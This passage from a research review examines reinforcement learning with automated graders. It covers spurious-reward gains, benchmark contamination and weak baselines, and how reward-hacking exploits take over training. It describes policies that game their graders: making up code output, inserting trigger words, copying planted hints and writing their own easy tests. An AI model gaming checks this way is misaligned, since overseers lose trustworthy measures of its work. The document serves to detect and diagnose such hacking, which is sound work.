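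In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 five-step problems and tested on 300 others, and the process was repeated with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and ended up scoring higher than the starting model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, it made small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these gradually disappeared on the ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones caused performance to collapse.

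Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not the model's mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment gives this conclusion some support but does not isolate the cause, because the training problems changed as well as the test, and long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in many ways besides being new. For example, writing code without being able to run it is little help in calculating a long decimal. A closer comparison would test the policies trained on DeepScaleR on new competition problems, as Shao and colleagues did with AIME 2025. The small gains there also suggest contamination, although 30 problems are too few to measure a difference of a few points well.

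### Signs of recall inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for evidence of memorization in the model's internal activity. They first measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong labels, its perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 questions but rose on the full text of question and answer. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high.

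The researchers then studied questions that the model answered wrongly before training with uninformative rewards and correctly afterwards, which they treat as leaked. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and their tests suggested that recall of an answer begins in layers 18 to 20. When they reset some of the weights in these layers to their values before this training, accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. Doing the same to layers 21 and 22 lowered it by 6 points. Accuracy on a comparison set from LiveMathBench stayed at 70% throughout.

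Yan and colleagues' choice of questions weakens this evidence. The leaked set should contain only questions that the starting model got wrong, yet that model scores 78% on it in this test. The model must already have been able to answer many of them under slightly different conditions. Yan and colleagues also treat MinervaMath as contaminated because training raised scores on it so much, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the benchmark's questions in Wu and colleagues' test. Either the model had memorised the solutions in another form, or something other than memory raised the score.

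A later experiment in the paper gives a rough idea of how much recall matters. Yan and colleagues trained a detector on the activity in layer 19 and halved the activity of 50 selected neurons whenever the detector signalled recall. The detector fired on 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions, and the policy then got 19 of the 128 wrong. It never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, and fired on only three of 200 questions from two other recent collections.

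So about 15% of the newly correct answers depended on activity that the intervention could disrupt. Recall could account for more than that, since the neurons remained half active and the rest of the network may store the same answers. But most of the new answers stayed correct, so the result does not show that recall explains most of the gain.

### Starting scores that were too low

Another part of the gain comes from underestimating the starting model's score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, so Alibaba had not trained it to follow instructions in a chat format. Wu and colleagues found that wrapping each question in the official chat template substantially lowered its MATH-500 score. They also found that the apparent gains from training mostly just raised the model to the score it had without the template before training.

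The wording of the prompt also affects scores. Shao and colleagues searched for prompts unrelated to mathematics and found that one made of placeholder text greatly improved the untrained model. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a gain of up to 19.4 points from such prompts. The table compares the effects on MATH-500, adding each reported gain to the starting score.

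| Prompt and training | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Default prompt, no training | 49.4% |
| Response forced to begin with Python, no training | 64.4% |
| Irrelevant prompt, no training | 68.8% |
| Default prompt, random rewards | 70.8% |
| Default prompt, correct rewards | 78.5% |

Random rewards raised the score only two points above what an irrelevant prompt achieved without any training. This comparison slightly overstates the prompt's effect, because the researchers chose the prompt for its high score. Even so, most of the gain from random rewards came from abilities that the starting model already had but did not show with the default prompt. Correct rewards added about eight more points, but the model had partly memorised the benchmark.

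This also helps explain the gain from random rewards. If a model performs far below its ability under one prompt, many changes to its weights might shift it to a style that works better, even if training supplies no information about mathematics. It is still unclear why the changes help so often. Clipping may be one reason, but Chen and colleagues' runs without it show that it cannot be the only one.

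Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem with starting scores when they examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of the papers, the starting model's reported score was so far below its official score that they could not tell how much the new method had improved the model.

### Published gains on Qwen models

These findings affect a large body of research, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. Not all of them use Qwen2.5-Math or the affected benchmarks, but Yan and colleagues found the same pattern of completed questions in Qwen3-8B. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links how well the model already suits the task to several other surprising results, such as the claim that one training example can do as much as a whole dataset.

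A useful control is to repeat the training with random rewards and report the difference. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did, and the 7.7 is a better estimate of what the correct answers contributed. Rewarding agreement with the starting model's majority vote raised the score by 27.1 points, 5.7 more than random rewards, so the majority-vote results on this model in the previous section need the same control. The control needs more than one random-reward run, because results vary so much with the seed and the stopping point.

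The control does not correct a poor starting score, so researchers also need to give the untrained model a suitable prompt and answer format. If changing the prompt alone raises a model's score from 49% to 69%, a trained score of 70% is only one point higher. Testing a second model family also helps, although a method's failure on Llama does not prove that its gain on Qwen was false, since Llama may lack an ability that the training improves.

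Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the random-reward gains still unsettled and recommend using benchmarks published after the model's training data ends. Such benchmarks quickly become less reliable for testing newer models. AIME 2025 was a clean test for Qwen2.5, but developers of models released in 2026 could have included its questions and solutions in their training data. Newly generated problems like those in RandomCalculation avoid this contamination, but so far they test little beyond arithmetic.

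## Why an exploit spreads suddenly

A policy can exploit a consistent grader error, but not random rewards. The exploit can stay rare for a long time before it takes over. In the run from *When the Judge Gets Played*, the score stayed flat for about 400 steps before it climbed. Such a climb can happen without any change in the grader or the data. A policy learns from an exploit only when it happens to write one, so the more often it writes the exploit, the faster the exploit spreads.

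### The advantage of a single accepted answer

Suppose a group has $G$ answers and the grader accepts only one of them, an exploit. The mean reward is $1/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the exploit's advantage is

$$\frac{1-1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\sqrt{G-1}$$

That is 1.73 for a group of four, 2.65 for eight and 7.94 for 64. (Programs that compute the standard deviation with $G-1$ get 2.47 for eight.) If the grader accepts $k$ answers, they each get only $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, which is 1 when the grader accepts half the group.

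An exploit has the largest advantage on questions that the policy otherwise fails. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* compared 12 pairs of training runs. Both runs in a pair used the same judge and starting policy, but one trained on hard questions and the other on easy ones. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to the hard questions and 61% to 67% of answers to the easy ones, which made an accepted exploit's advantage about 2.6 times as large on the hard questions. The policy learned an exploit on the hard questions in seven pairs and on the easy questions in none. The hard and easy questions also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

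The exploit spreads slowly while it is rare, even with a large advantage. If the policy writes it once in 1,000 answers, only about one in 125 groups of eight answers contains it.

### A toy model of the takeoff

The following model is an illustration, not a fit to any run. The policy has one parameter $\theta$ and writes the exploit with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The grader accepts the exploit and nothing else. Groups are very large, so a share $p$ of every group earns the reward, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO's average update to $\theta$ is then proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A small change in $\theta$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

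$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}, \qquad \eta t = \frac{2(2p-1)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} + \text{constant}$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. The fraction in the solution is −63.2 at $p$ = 0.1%, −8.3 at 5% and 8.3 at 95%. Growth from 0.1% to 5% therefore takes 54.9 units of time and growth from 5% to 95% takes 16.5, so the first stretch is about 3.3 times as long. If it lasts 400 steps, the takeover lasts about 120.

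| Share of answers with the exploit | Step |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 1% | 317 |
| 5% | 400 |
| 50% | 460 |
| 95% | 520 |

For most of the quiet stretch, the exploit's rate grows from 0.1% to 1%, which would add only one or two accepted answers on a benchmark of 150 questions. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives some evidence that other measurements can show growth that the benchmark score barely shows. Its probe score, intended to capture a precursor of hacking, crossed a threshold near step 124 on average, about 40 steps before policies were hacking steadily.

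The ratio of 3.3 depends on the group size and on how common the exploit is at the start. With groups of eight, most groups contain no exploit at first, and the same calculation gives a quiet stretch about 17 times as long as the takeover. If the exploit starts at 0.5% instead, still with groups of eight, the ratio is about 3.3 again. We therefore can't tell from a score curve alone how common an exploit was at the start.

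Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes runs that come close to the toy model's assumptions. The company trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one chosen word. The table compares the results with those of the toy model, whose speed I set to match the results for "midnight".

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach 50% | Toy model |
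|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 | 57 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 41 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 33 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 7 |

The model predicts the right order but has "Tuesday" spreading much too fast. With 128 stories per step, the word would at first appear only about once every five steps, so the model's assumption of very large groups is badly wrong here. The starting rate is also uncertain, because the published percentages match counts out of 640 stories, which would mean "Tuesday" appeared only once.

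Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe. The experiment supports this only down to about 0.16%.

### Competition with right answers

In real training, right answers also earn rewards. Prime Intellect tested this situation by combining the secret reward, now for the word "silver", with a reward for following writing instructions. The exploit spread faster when the instructions left the model little else to learn. "Silver" reached half of the responses in 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every instruction at once, which it almost never did, and in 47 steps when the only instruction was so easy that the model already followed it. It took 77 steps when the model earned partial credit for seven instructions and could improve gradually.

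Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the competition mathematically. Let $a$ be the share of answers the grader accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the policy's weights must move to make right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers more likely. If training follows the exact average gradient, then

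$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a(1-a)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first term is positive if learning to prefer right answers to rejected ones also favours accepted wrong answers over right ones. It can also be negative, and then real learning holds the exploit back. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so the push toward wrong answers gets stronger as their share grows.

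The outcome can depend on the share of accepted answers that are wrong when training starts. In one simulation, accuracy rose when this share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%. The reward rose in all three cases.

They also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier digits wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

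The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% answers the grader would reject. The experiment therefore shows how completely a common exploit can displace correct answers, but not how a policy finds a rare exploit.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no method using only the grader's records is guaranteed to reduce exploits without losing right answers, because the same records could arise if every accepted answer were right. When they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, accuracy reached 95.2%.

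### Delay, plateau and collapse

Some exploits displace right answers, while others only stop the policy from improving. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this difference using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with an exact grader and added one kind of error at a time. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four answers per question, then tested the policies on 500 new sums.

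| Grader's error | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
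| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the formula in the first section suggests. But OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the grader rejected half of its correct answers, and the experiment doesn't show whether longer training would have closed that gap.

Consistent rejections also caused a delay, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer that a language detector identified as English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

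The two trigger words had very different effects on accuracy. With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start and then solved the sum as usual. Once nearly every answer contained the word and earned the reward, the advantages vanished and accuracy plateaued. With "python", the policy wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave about −33.05 instead of 79.637. Training had replaced a working method with made-up output, so accuracy collapsed.

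Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. They calculate the advantage $A_i^{\text{exact}}$ that each answer $i$ would get from the exact grader, then average it over the set $S_t$ of answers that contain the trigger $t$:

$$C_t = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^{\text{exact}}}{|S_t|}$$

Suppose two of four answers are right, so the exact advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A trigger that appears in both right answers and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 1/3, while a trigger that appears only in wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −1.

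The value depends on the model as well as the word. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate on MATH-500 when it wrote Python, so rewarding "python" would probably have done less damage there.

To test the measure, the researchers trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers, one per run. Four examples show the main outcomes:

| Trigger | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
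|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. With "reason step by", for instance, the policy repeated the prompt instead of answering. Triggers with a positive advantage tended to cause a plateau, even if they were initially less common, because they spread along with right answers. Less common triggers with a negative advantage tended to disappear. The grader always accepted them, so presumably right answers spread faster and replaced them.

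All 51 triggers appeared in 5% to 15% of answers before training. By the toy model's standard, even the less common ones were already past the early period of little visible change. The experiment therefore helps explain how an exploit affects accuracy, but it provides little evidence about when a much rarer one would start to spread rapidly.

The spread of the exploit also depended on how reliably it was rewarded. When the grader accepted "python" answers only half the time, the policies did not adopt the exploit and learned almost as well as with an exact grader. When it accepted them 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but neither model collapsed completely.

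The grader's overall error rate was a poor predictor of the policy's final accuracy. In one test, the grader accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one. Limiting this to one side reduced the number of grading errors, but the policy ended up less accurate, probably because the grader now rewarded consistent errors in that direction.

Occasionally using an exact grader can prevent much of the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth step, policies that would have reached a plateau mostly kept improving. When the trigger was "python", using the exact grader at every tenth step only slowed the collapse, while using it at every second step prevented it. In most cases the policy kept the trigger but learned to combine it with a right answer. The flawed grader then accepted every response, so most of the useful training signal came from the exact grader. The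 trigger could still be detected after accuracy had recovered.

### Four patterns in explanations of access rules

Arunkumar and colleagues found related outcomes when they trained models to explain access decisions, the task with an exact oracle described earlier. The true reward started at 0.731 and reached 0.838 and 0.905 in two 150-step runs with an exact grader. The table shows the results of training for the same number of steps with flawed graders.

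| Pattern | Example of a flawed grader | Effect on training | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Ignores irrelevant features | Policy cites more and more features | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Starvation | Checks only "allow" or "block" | 137 of 150 steps have no learning signal | 0.714 |
| Dilution | Misreads each feature with 15% probability | Signal becomes weaker, without padding | 0.678 and 0.648 |
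| Little harm | Has one access rule missing | Policy still learns nearly as well | 0.875 and 0.840 |

Starvation resembles the plateau with "Certainly", because nearly every answer earned the reward. The grader with a missing rule scored the explanations inaccurately but usually ranked them correctly, and GRPO depends mainly on the ranking.

Random errors did more than slow learning in the dilution runs, which ended below their starting point and lost about as much true reward as the padding runs. But the grader had a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, so it made at least one mistake on about 80% of explanations. When that chance was 5%, the policy still improved to 0.821.

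Before training, the researchers gave each grader pairs of constructed explanations and recorded how often it preferred the worse one, counting a tie as half an error. The error rate was 50.4% for the grader that checked only the decision, 20.8% for the one that ignored irrelevant features and 4.2% for the one with a missing rule. Three measurements together predicted which pattern would appear: this error rate, whether the grader tended to overrate or underrate explanations, and how often every answer in a group got the same reward in a short pilot run.

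They did not predict the amount of damage on a different system. In ten further runs with other software and settings, the padding grader always led to a lower true reward than the exact grader, but the gap was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original runs. None of the explanations the researchers tested accounts for the smaller gap.

### Errors shared across questions

An exploit spreads more easily if it works on many questions. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this with a tiny transformer that answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems. It had only 100 possible answers to choose from, so they could calculate every probability exactly.

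The grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer per problem. In one version, each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, while in another, all 64 problems shared the same one. The grader made the same number of errors in both. Before training, wrong answers made up about 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers. After training, this share averaged 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, with accuracy at 97.4%, and 16.0% when they all shared one, with accuracy at 84.0%.

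The average rise to 16.0% was too small to distinguish from chance. But with sampled GRPO in groups of eight, the shared wrong answer rose by 66 percentage points, while separate wrong answers fell by about 10 points.

As with majority voting, the cause is that all the problems share one set of weights. Training on problems where the grader accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on the others too, while training on problems where the grader rejects it makes it less likely. In a simplified version of the analysis, the effect of this sharing is roughly proportional to $u - V$, where $u$ is the share of problems on which the grader accepts the wrong answer and $V$ is the share of all answers it accepts. An error can therefore become more common early in training and less common later, as right answers raise $V$. When the researchers gave every problem its own copy of the network,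 the number of problems that shared an error no longer mattered.

They also compared two repairs to a grader that had both kinds of error. Each repair removed the same number of accepted wrong answers, so counting grader errors would not have distinguished them. But removing the shared error left the policy more accurate than removing the other kind, by 8 percentage points at one learning rate and 38 at a higher one.

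This fits the cases in earlier sections. A bracket, a heading or "Thought Process:" can appear with any question, so nearly every question can reinforce it. The wrong answers that Yue and Vance selected with a hash function had no common feature, and the policy did not carry them over to new questions. But the multiplication experiment is much simpler than language model training, and Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers in advance.

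### One exploited judge in a sweep

In the toy model, similar runs can look completely different. Halving the exploit's starting share from 0.1% to 0.05% extends the quiet stretch from 400 steps to about 590. If both runs stopped at step 550, the one that started at 0.1% would have a spectacular score and the other would look healthy, although its score might also take off if training continued. With groups of eight, halving the starting share roughly doubles the quiet stretch.

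*Which Loopholes Get Found?* supports this dependence on early frequency. In all 12 of its main runs with a takeoff, the policy first learned the exploit with the most expected rewards per step, the estimate described earlier. In six of these runs, the judge accepted a different exploit more often. Doubling the estimate roughly halved the time to takeoff, as the toy model predicts for small groups. Each exploit earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it took off. However, the researchers had planted the exploits by fine-tuning, and without this fine-tuning none took off within 300 steps.

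Chance also affects when an exploit spreads, even with identical settings. For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs in which Qwen3 models learned to cheat on programming problems, for example by writing their own easy tests. They defined the onset as the first training step at which the model cheated in at least half of its responses. When they used five runs to predict the median onset of five others with the same settings, the average error was 23.5%. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model had a lower error of 11.3%. It tracks how often each problem produces right answers and exploits, and how rewards on one problem affect the others.

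In these runs, the starting rate of the exploit did not determine when it spread, and some policies that used it more often before training took longer to reach a rate of 50%. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem also affected the timing. Starting with easy problems tended to make the exploit spread earlier, possibly because the hard problems were then grouped together later in training, when few right answers competed with the exploit.

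Runs can differ in outcome as well as timing. In ten runs by Li and colleagues with the same shared error and settings, wrong answers ended up with between 2% and 56% of the accepted probability. By contrast, when Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiments with three random seeds, each trigger produced the same kind of outcome every time.

Differences between models may also explain why only one of Su's judges was exploited, since the other three runs on HotpotQA alone used other models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that the tendency to hack varied substantially between model families trained under identical conditions. In the runs with mixed data, the mathematics problems also gave the policies something else to learn.

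All of these explanations are compatible with one takeoff in 12 possible runs. Saved answers from the first hundred steps could help distinguish them. If Qwen3-4B wrote the accepted style far more often than the other models from the start, the model itself is the more likely cause. If the early rates were similar, chance is more plausible, and some of the apparently healthy runs may have ended before the exploit could spread.

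## Tests that separate a false jump from a real gain

A rare correct method can spread through a policy's answers the same way a rare exploit can. Either way, the score stays flat at first and then climbs steeply, so the shape of the curve can't show whether a jump is real. Testing the saved answers usually can, and it takes far less compute than repeating the training.

### Sudden gains that were real

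Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to describe each factory in a programming language the researchers had invented, so it could not have memorised solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept tapes containing a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A checker ran every program on a set of test cases.

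Before training, the model solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. It could not learn from a reward given only for fully correct programs, because no rollout earned it. The researchers therefore first rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed, and the model began to write an occasional correct program. They then rewarded only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were correct. Then that percentage rose sharply, and the final policy solved essentially all the test puzzles.

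The flat stretch is about as long as the one in *When the Judge Gets Played*, but this gain is hard to attribute to reward hacking. The starting model had failed about 12,800 times, and changing the layout or wording of a wrong program will not make it pass. The checker is still imperfect, because a program could pass the test cases and fail on others.

Sun and colleagues saw similar jumps on a second family of puzzles, in a Nemotron model with 14 billion parameters, and in programs that simulate bouncing balls. The bouncing-ball policy also solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, while the starting model had solved almost none. Neither the policy nor the starting model could handle problems with qualitatively new behaviour, such as perfectly periodic paths. On a harder family of puzzles, the method never produced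 a jump.

A theoretical paper by Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), *On the Learning Dynamics of RLVR at the Edge of Competence*, predicts such stalls and jumps when the training problems leave a large gap in difficulty.

### Gains from format and answer extraction

A score can also jump because the policy learns to put its answer where the grader checks for it. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by scoring every response twice. Strict accuracy requires the right answer to be inside the tags or box that the training reward requires. Lenient accuracy also accepts a right answer given as the final number. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

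| Measure | Before training | After 600 steps | After 2,000 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 5.0% | 17.5% | 40.8% |
| Lenient accuracy | 27.5% | 30.8% | 40.8% |
| Responses in the required format | 9.2% | 53.3% | 98.3% |

In the first 600 steps, strict accuracy more than tripled while lenient accuracy rose by 3.3 points. That 3.3-point rise may be noise, because a second evaluation of the untrained model measured lenient accuracy at 30.0%. Du and colleagues attribute a modest real gain in reasoning to the longer training. Their confidence intervals imply a test of 120 questions. On a test of that size, a rise from 30.0% to 40.8% is about 1.8 standard errors, so the gain is plausible but not certain.

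The same run can look like a success or a failure depending on the program that extracts the answer. Three extractors gave very different results on 500 responses that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote to GSM8K problems. The first searched for the right number anywhere in the response. It recognised 96% of the right answers, but 30% of the responses it accepted were wrong, because the number appeared by accident in the working. The second took the last number in the response. It recognised 91% of the right answers, and only 4% of the responses it accepted were wrong. The third searched only inside the answer tags and recognised 31% of the right answers.

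In a short training run that used the tag extractor for the reward, accuracy measured with that extractor rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, but accuracy measured by taking the last number in each response as the answer rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%. The policy had mostly learned to write the tags, which appeared in 42% of responses at the start and 89% at the end.

In a run that rewarded format alone, format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy by the last number fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Nearly all of the rise in compliance came in the first 20 steps, so the run looked successful judging by the training reward. With a reward that combined accuracy and format, both improved. Each of these runs used a single seed and a tiny test set, but the drop in accuracy is too large to put down to chance. In the experiments with spurious rewards, however, a format reward raised the MATH-500 score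 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Anyone reporting a gain should give strict accuracy, lenient accuracy and the share of responses in the right format, for both the starting model and the trained one. Another quick check is to show the starting model a few worked examples. When Du and colleagues did this, the starting model's score on GSM8K rose from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the examples produced only about a third of the gain from training.

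### The tests in order of cost

The table lists the tests from cheapest to most expensive, with the result to expect under each meaning of a higher score.

| Test | The grader accepts more wrong answers | The policy is more reliable at what it could already do | The policy has new ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the newly accepted answers | Many are empty, padded or wrong | Mostly right, often just better finished or laid out | Mostly right |
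| Match answers against references | Matches stay flat | Matches rise | Matches rise |
| Regrade with an unrelated grader | Gain shrinks or disappears | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| Give the starting model a better prompt or many attempts | Little use until the grader is sound | Most of the gap closes | Gap remains |
| Use new questions and an unrelated grader | No gain | Gain remains, unless it came from memorised answers | Gain remains on similar questions |
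| Train with random rewards | No similar jump | Sometimes a similar gain | Little or no gain |
| Repeat with other seeds and model families | Jump is often absent | Gain depends on the starting model | Gain recurs in models able to learn the task |

Reading the model's answers takes about an hour. The most useful ones to read are accepted answers to questions where the grader rejected the model's answer before training, side by side with those old answers. If nearly all of the new answers exploit the grader, the first few will show it. If only one in ten does, a random sample of 20 will contain no exploits about 12% of the time, and a sample of 50 about 0.5% of the time.

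Reading answers to both training and benchmark questions is worthwhile. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, responses to the training questions shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the policy had learned to write a bare answer in tags. It still wrote full solutions on GSM8K and MATH-500, so reading only the benchmark answers would not have revealed the problem. Reading can expose empty answers, but it can't rule out a confident false statement about an obscure fact, or a copied answer followed by plausible reasoning.

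Comparing answers with reference answers catches false statements. If the judge accepts many more answers but the number that match the references stays flat, the judge's errors almost certainly caused the increase. Matching works poorly on long answers, and it doesn't distinguish copied or memorised answers from ones the policy worked out.

When a program can't check answers by matching, a second grader can regrade them. It should score both the old and the new answers, because some graders are more lenient than others and only the change in score matters. It should also make different mistakes from the first grader, which is hard to arrange. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent votes. A panel of judges from several companies, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, is therefore less independent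 than it looks. If the gain survives regrading, it can't be due to an exploit that works only on the first grader, but it could still be due to one that fools both.

A developer can also regrade answers during training and set an alarm for exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a hidden rule checker graded 200 answers every ten steps. The researchers recorded an exploit when, in two consecutive tests, one kind of answer that the judge accepted but the checker rejected was at least five percentage points more common than at the start. The checker agreed with a person on 195 of 200 answers, and the other five were right answers outside the required box.

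Testing a model on questions newer than its training data helps rule out memorised answers as the cause of a score jump. It doesn't rule out an exploit of the judge if the same judge grades the new questions. The starting model needs a score on the new test too, because a drop from one year's AIME to the next may only mean that the exam was harder.

If training with random rewards reproduces most of a gain under a sound grader, the correct answers in the training data contributed little to that gain, as with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If random rewards produce no gain, the original gain depended on what the grader accepted, and the model could still have been exploiting the grader.

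Repeating the original training is expensive and often less informative than people expect. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, policies exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard questions with planted exploits. The rate of planted exploits varied between runs, so chance was not the only cause. But Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which the policy collapsed in 5 of 10 seeds with the same judge, mostly into empty answers. If an exploit appears in half of all runs, one rerun has a 50% chance of missing it, and five reruns have a 3% chance of all missing it. A jump that recurs in every run may still be false, because an easy exploit will recur too.

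Another model family shows how far a result generalises, but it can't settle whether the first gain was real.

### How far a score can move by chance

If a model answers $n$ questions and a share $p$ of the answers pass, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Before training, Su's judge accepted 8 of 150 SimpleQA answers (5.3%, with a standard error of 1.8 points). After training, it accepted 47 (31.3%, with a standard error of 3.8 points). The usual interval of two standard errors either side works badly for scores near zero. Wilson's method, which allows for this, gives 95% intervals of 2.7% to 10.2% before training and 24.5% to 39.1% after.

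The difference is 26 points, with a standard error of 4.2 if the two sets of answers are independent. But both models answered the same 150 questions, so the correct standard error is between 3.6 and 4.5, depending on how many questions both passed. The rise is at least 5.8 standard errors, so an unlucky choice of questions can't explain it. However, this calculation only shows that the judge's verdicts changed, and it would give the same result if all 47 answers were right.

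By the same arithmetic, Su's reference-match test excludes a large real gain but not a small one. The number of matching answers fell from 12 to 10, a change of −1.3 points with a standard error of about 3, which is compatible with a real gain of four points.

On a test with 30 questions, one question is worth 3.3 points, and a score of 30% has a standard error of 8.4 points. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure is probably the spread between the best and worst runs, because independent answers to 30 fixed questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Many published gains are smaller than 5 points.

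"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" recommends averaging at least ten runs to bring the noise from random seeds below three points. One model's AIME 2024 score also varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters with different hardware, and changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. In retests of published models under uniform conditions, reinforcement learning brought little or no significant gain to models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Base models gained more, but often still scored below ordinary instruction-tuned models.

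Averaging a few answers per question is not enough to make scores on a small test reliable. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports scores for Qwen3-1.7B averaged over eight answers per question. On problems from a 2025 Harvard–MIT contest, three seeds still gave 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1%. The average over four contests varied much less, from 34.0% to 35.3%.

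Sampling more answers per question also can't make up for having few questions. It gives a precise score on those 30 problems, but the model might score higher or lower on another 30.

### Does pass@k measure new ability?

Once a sound grader has confirmed a gain, it remains to be seen whether the policy can do something new. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right, averaged over the questions. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a question are right, the standard estimate is

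$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 right answers out of 64, for example, pass@1 is 3% and pass@16 is 44%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than the trained one when each had 128 attempts per problem ($k$ = 128). Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but that the model also loses the ability to find some others.

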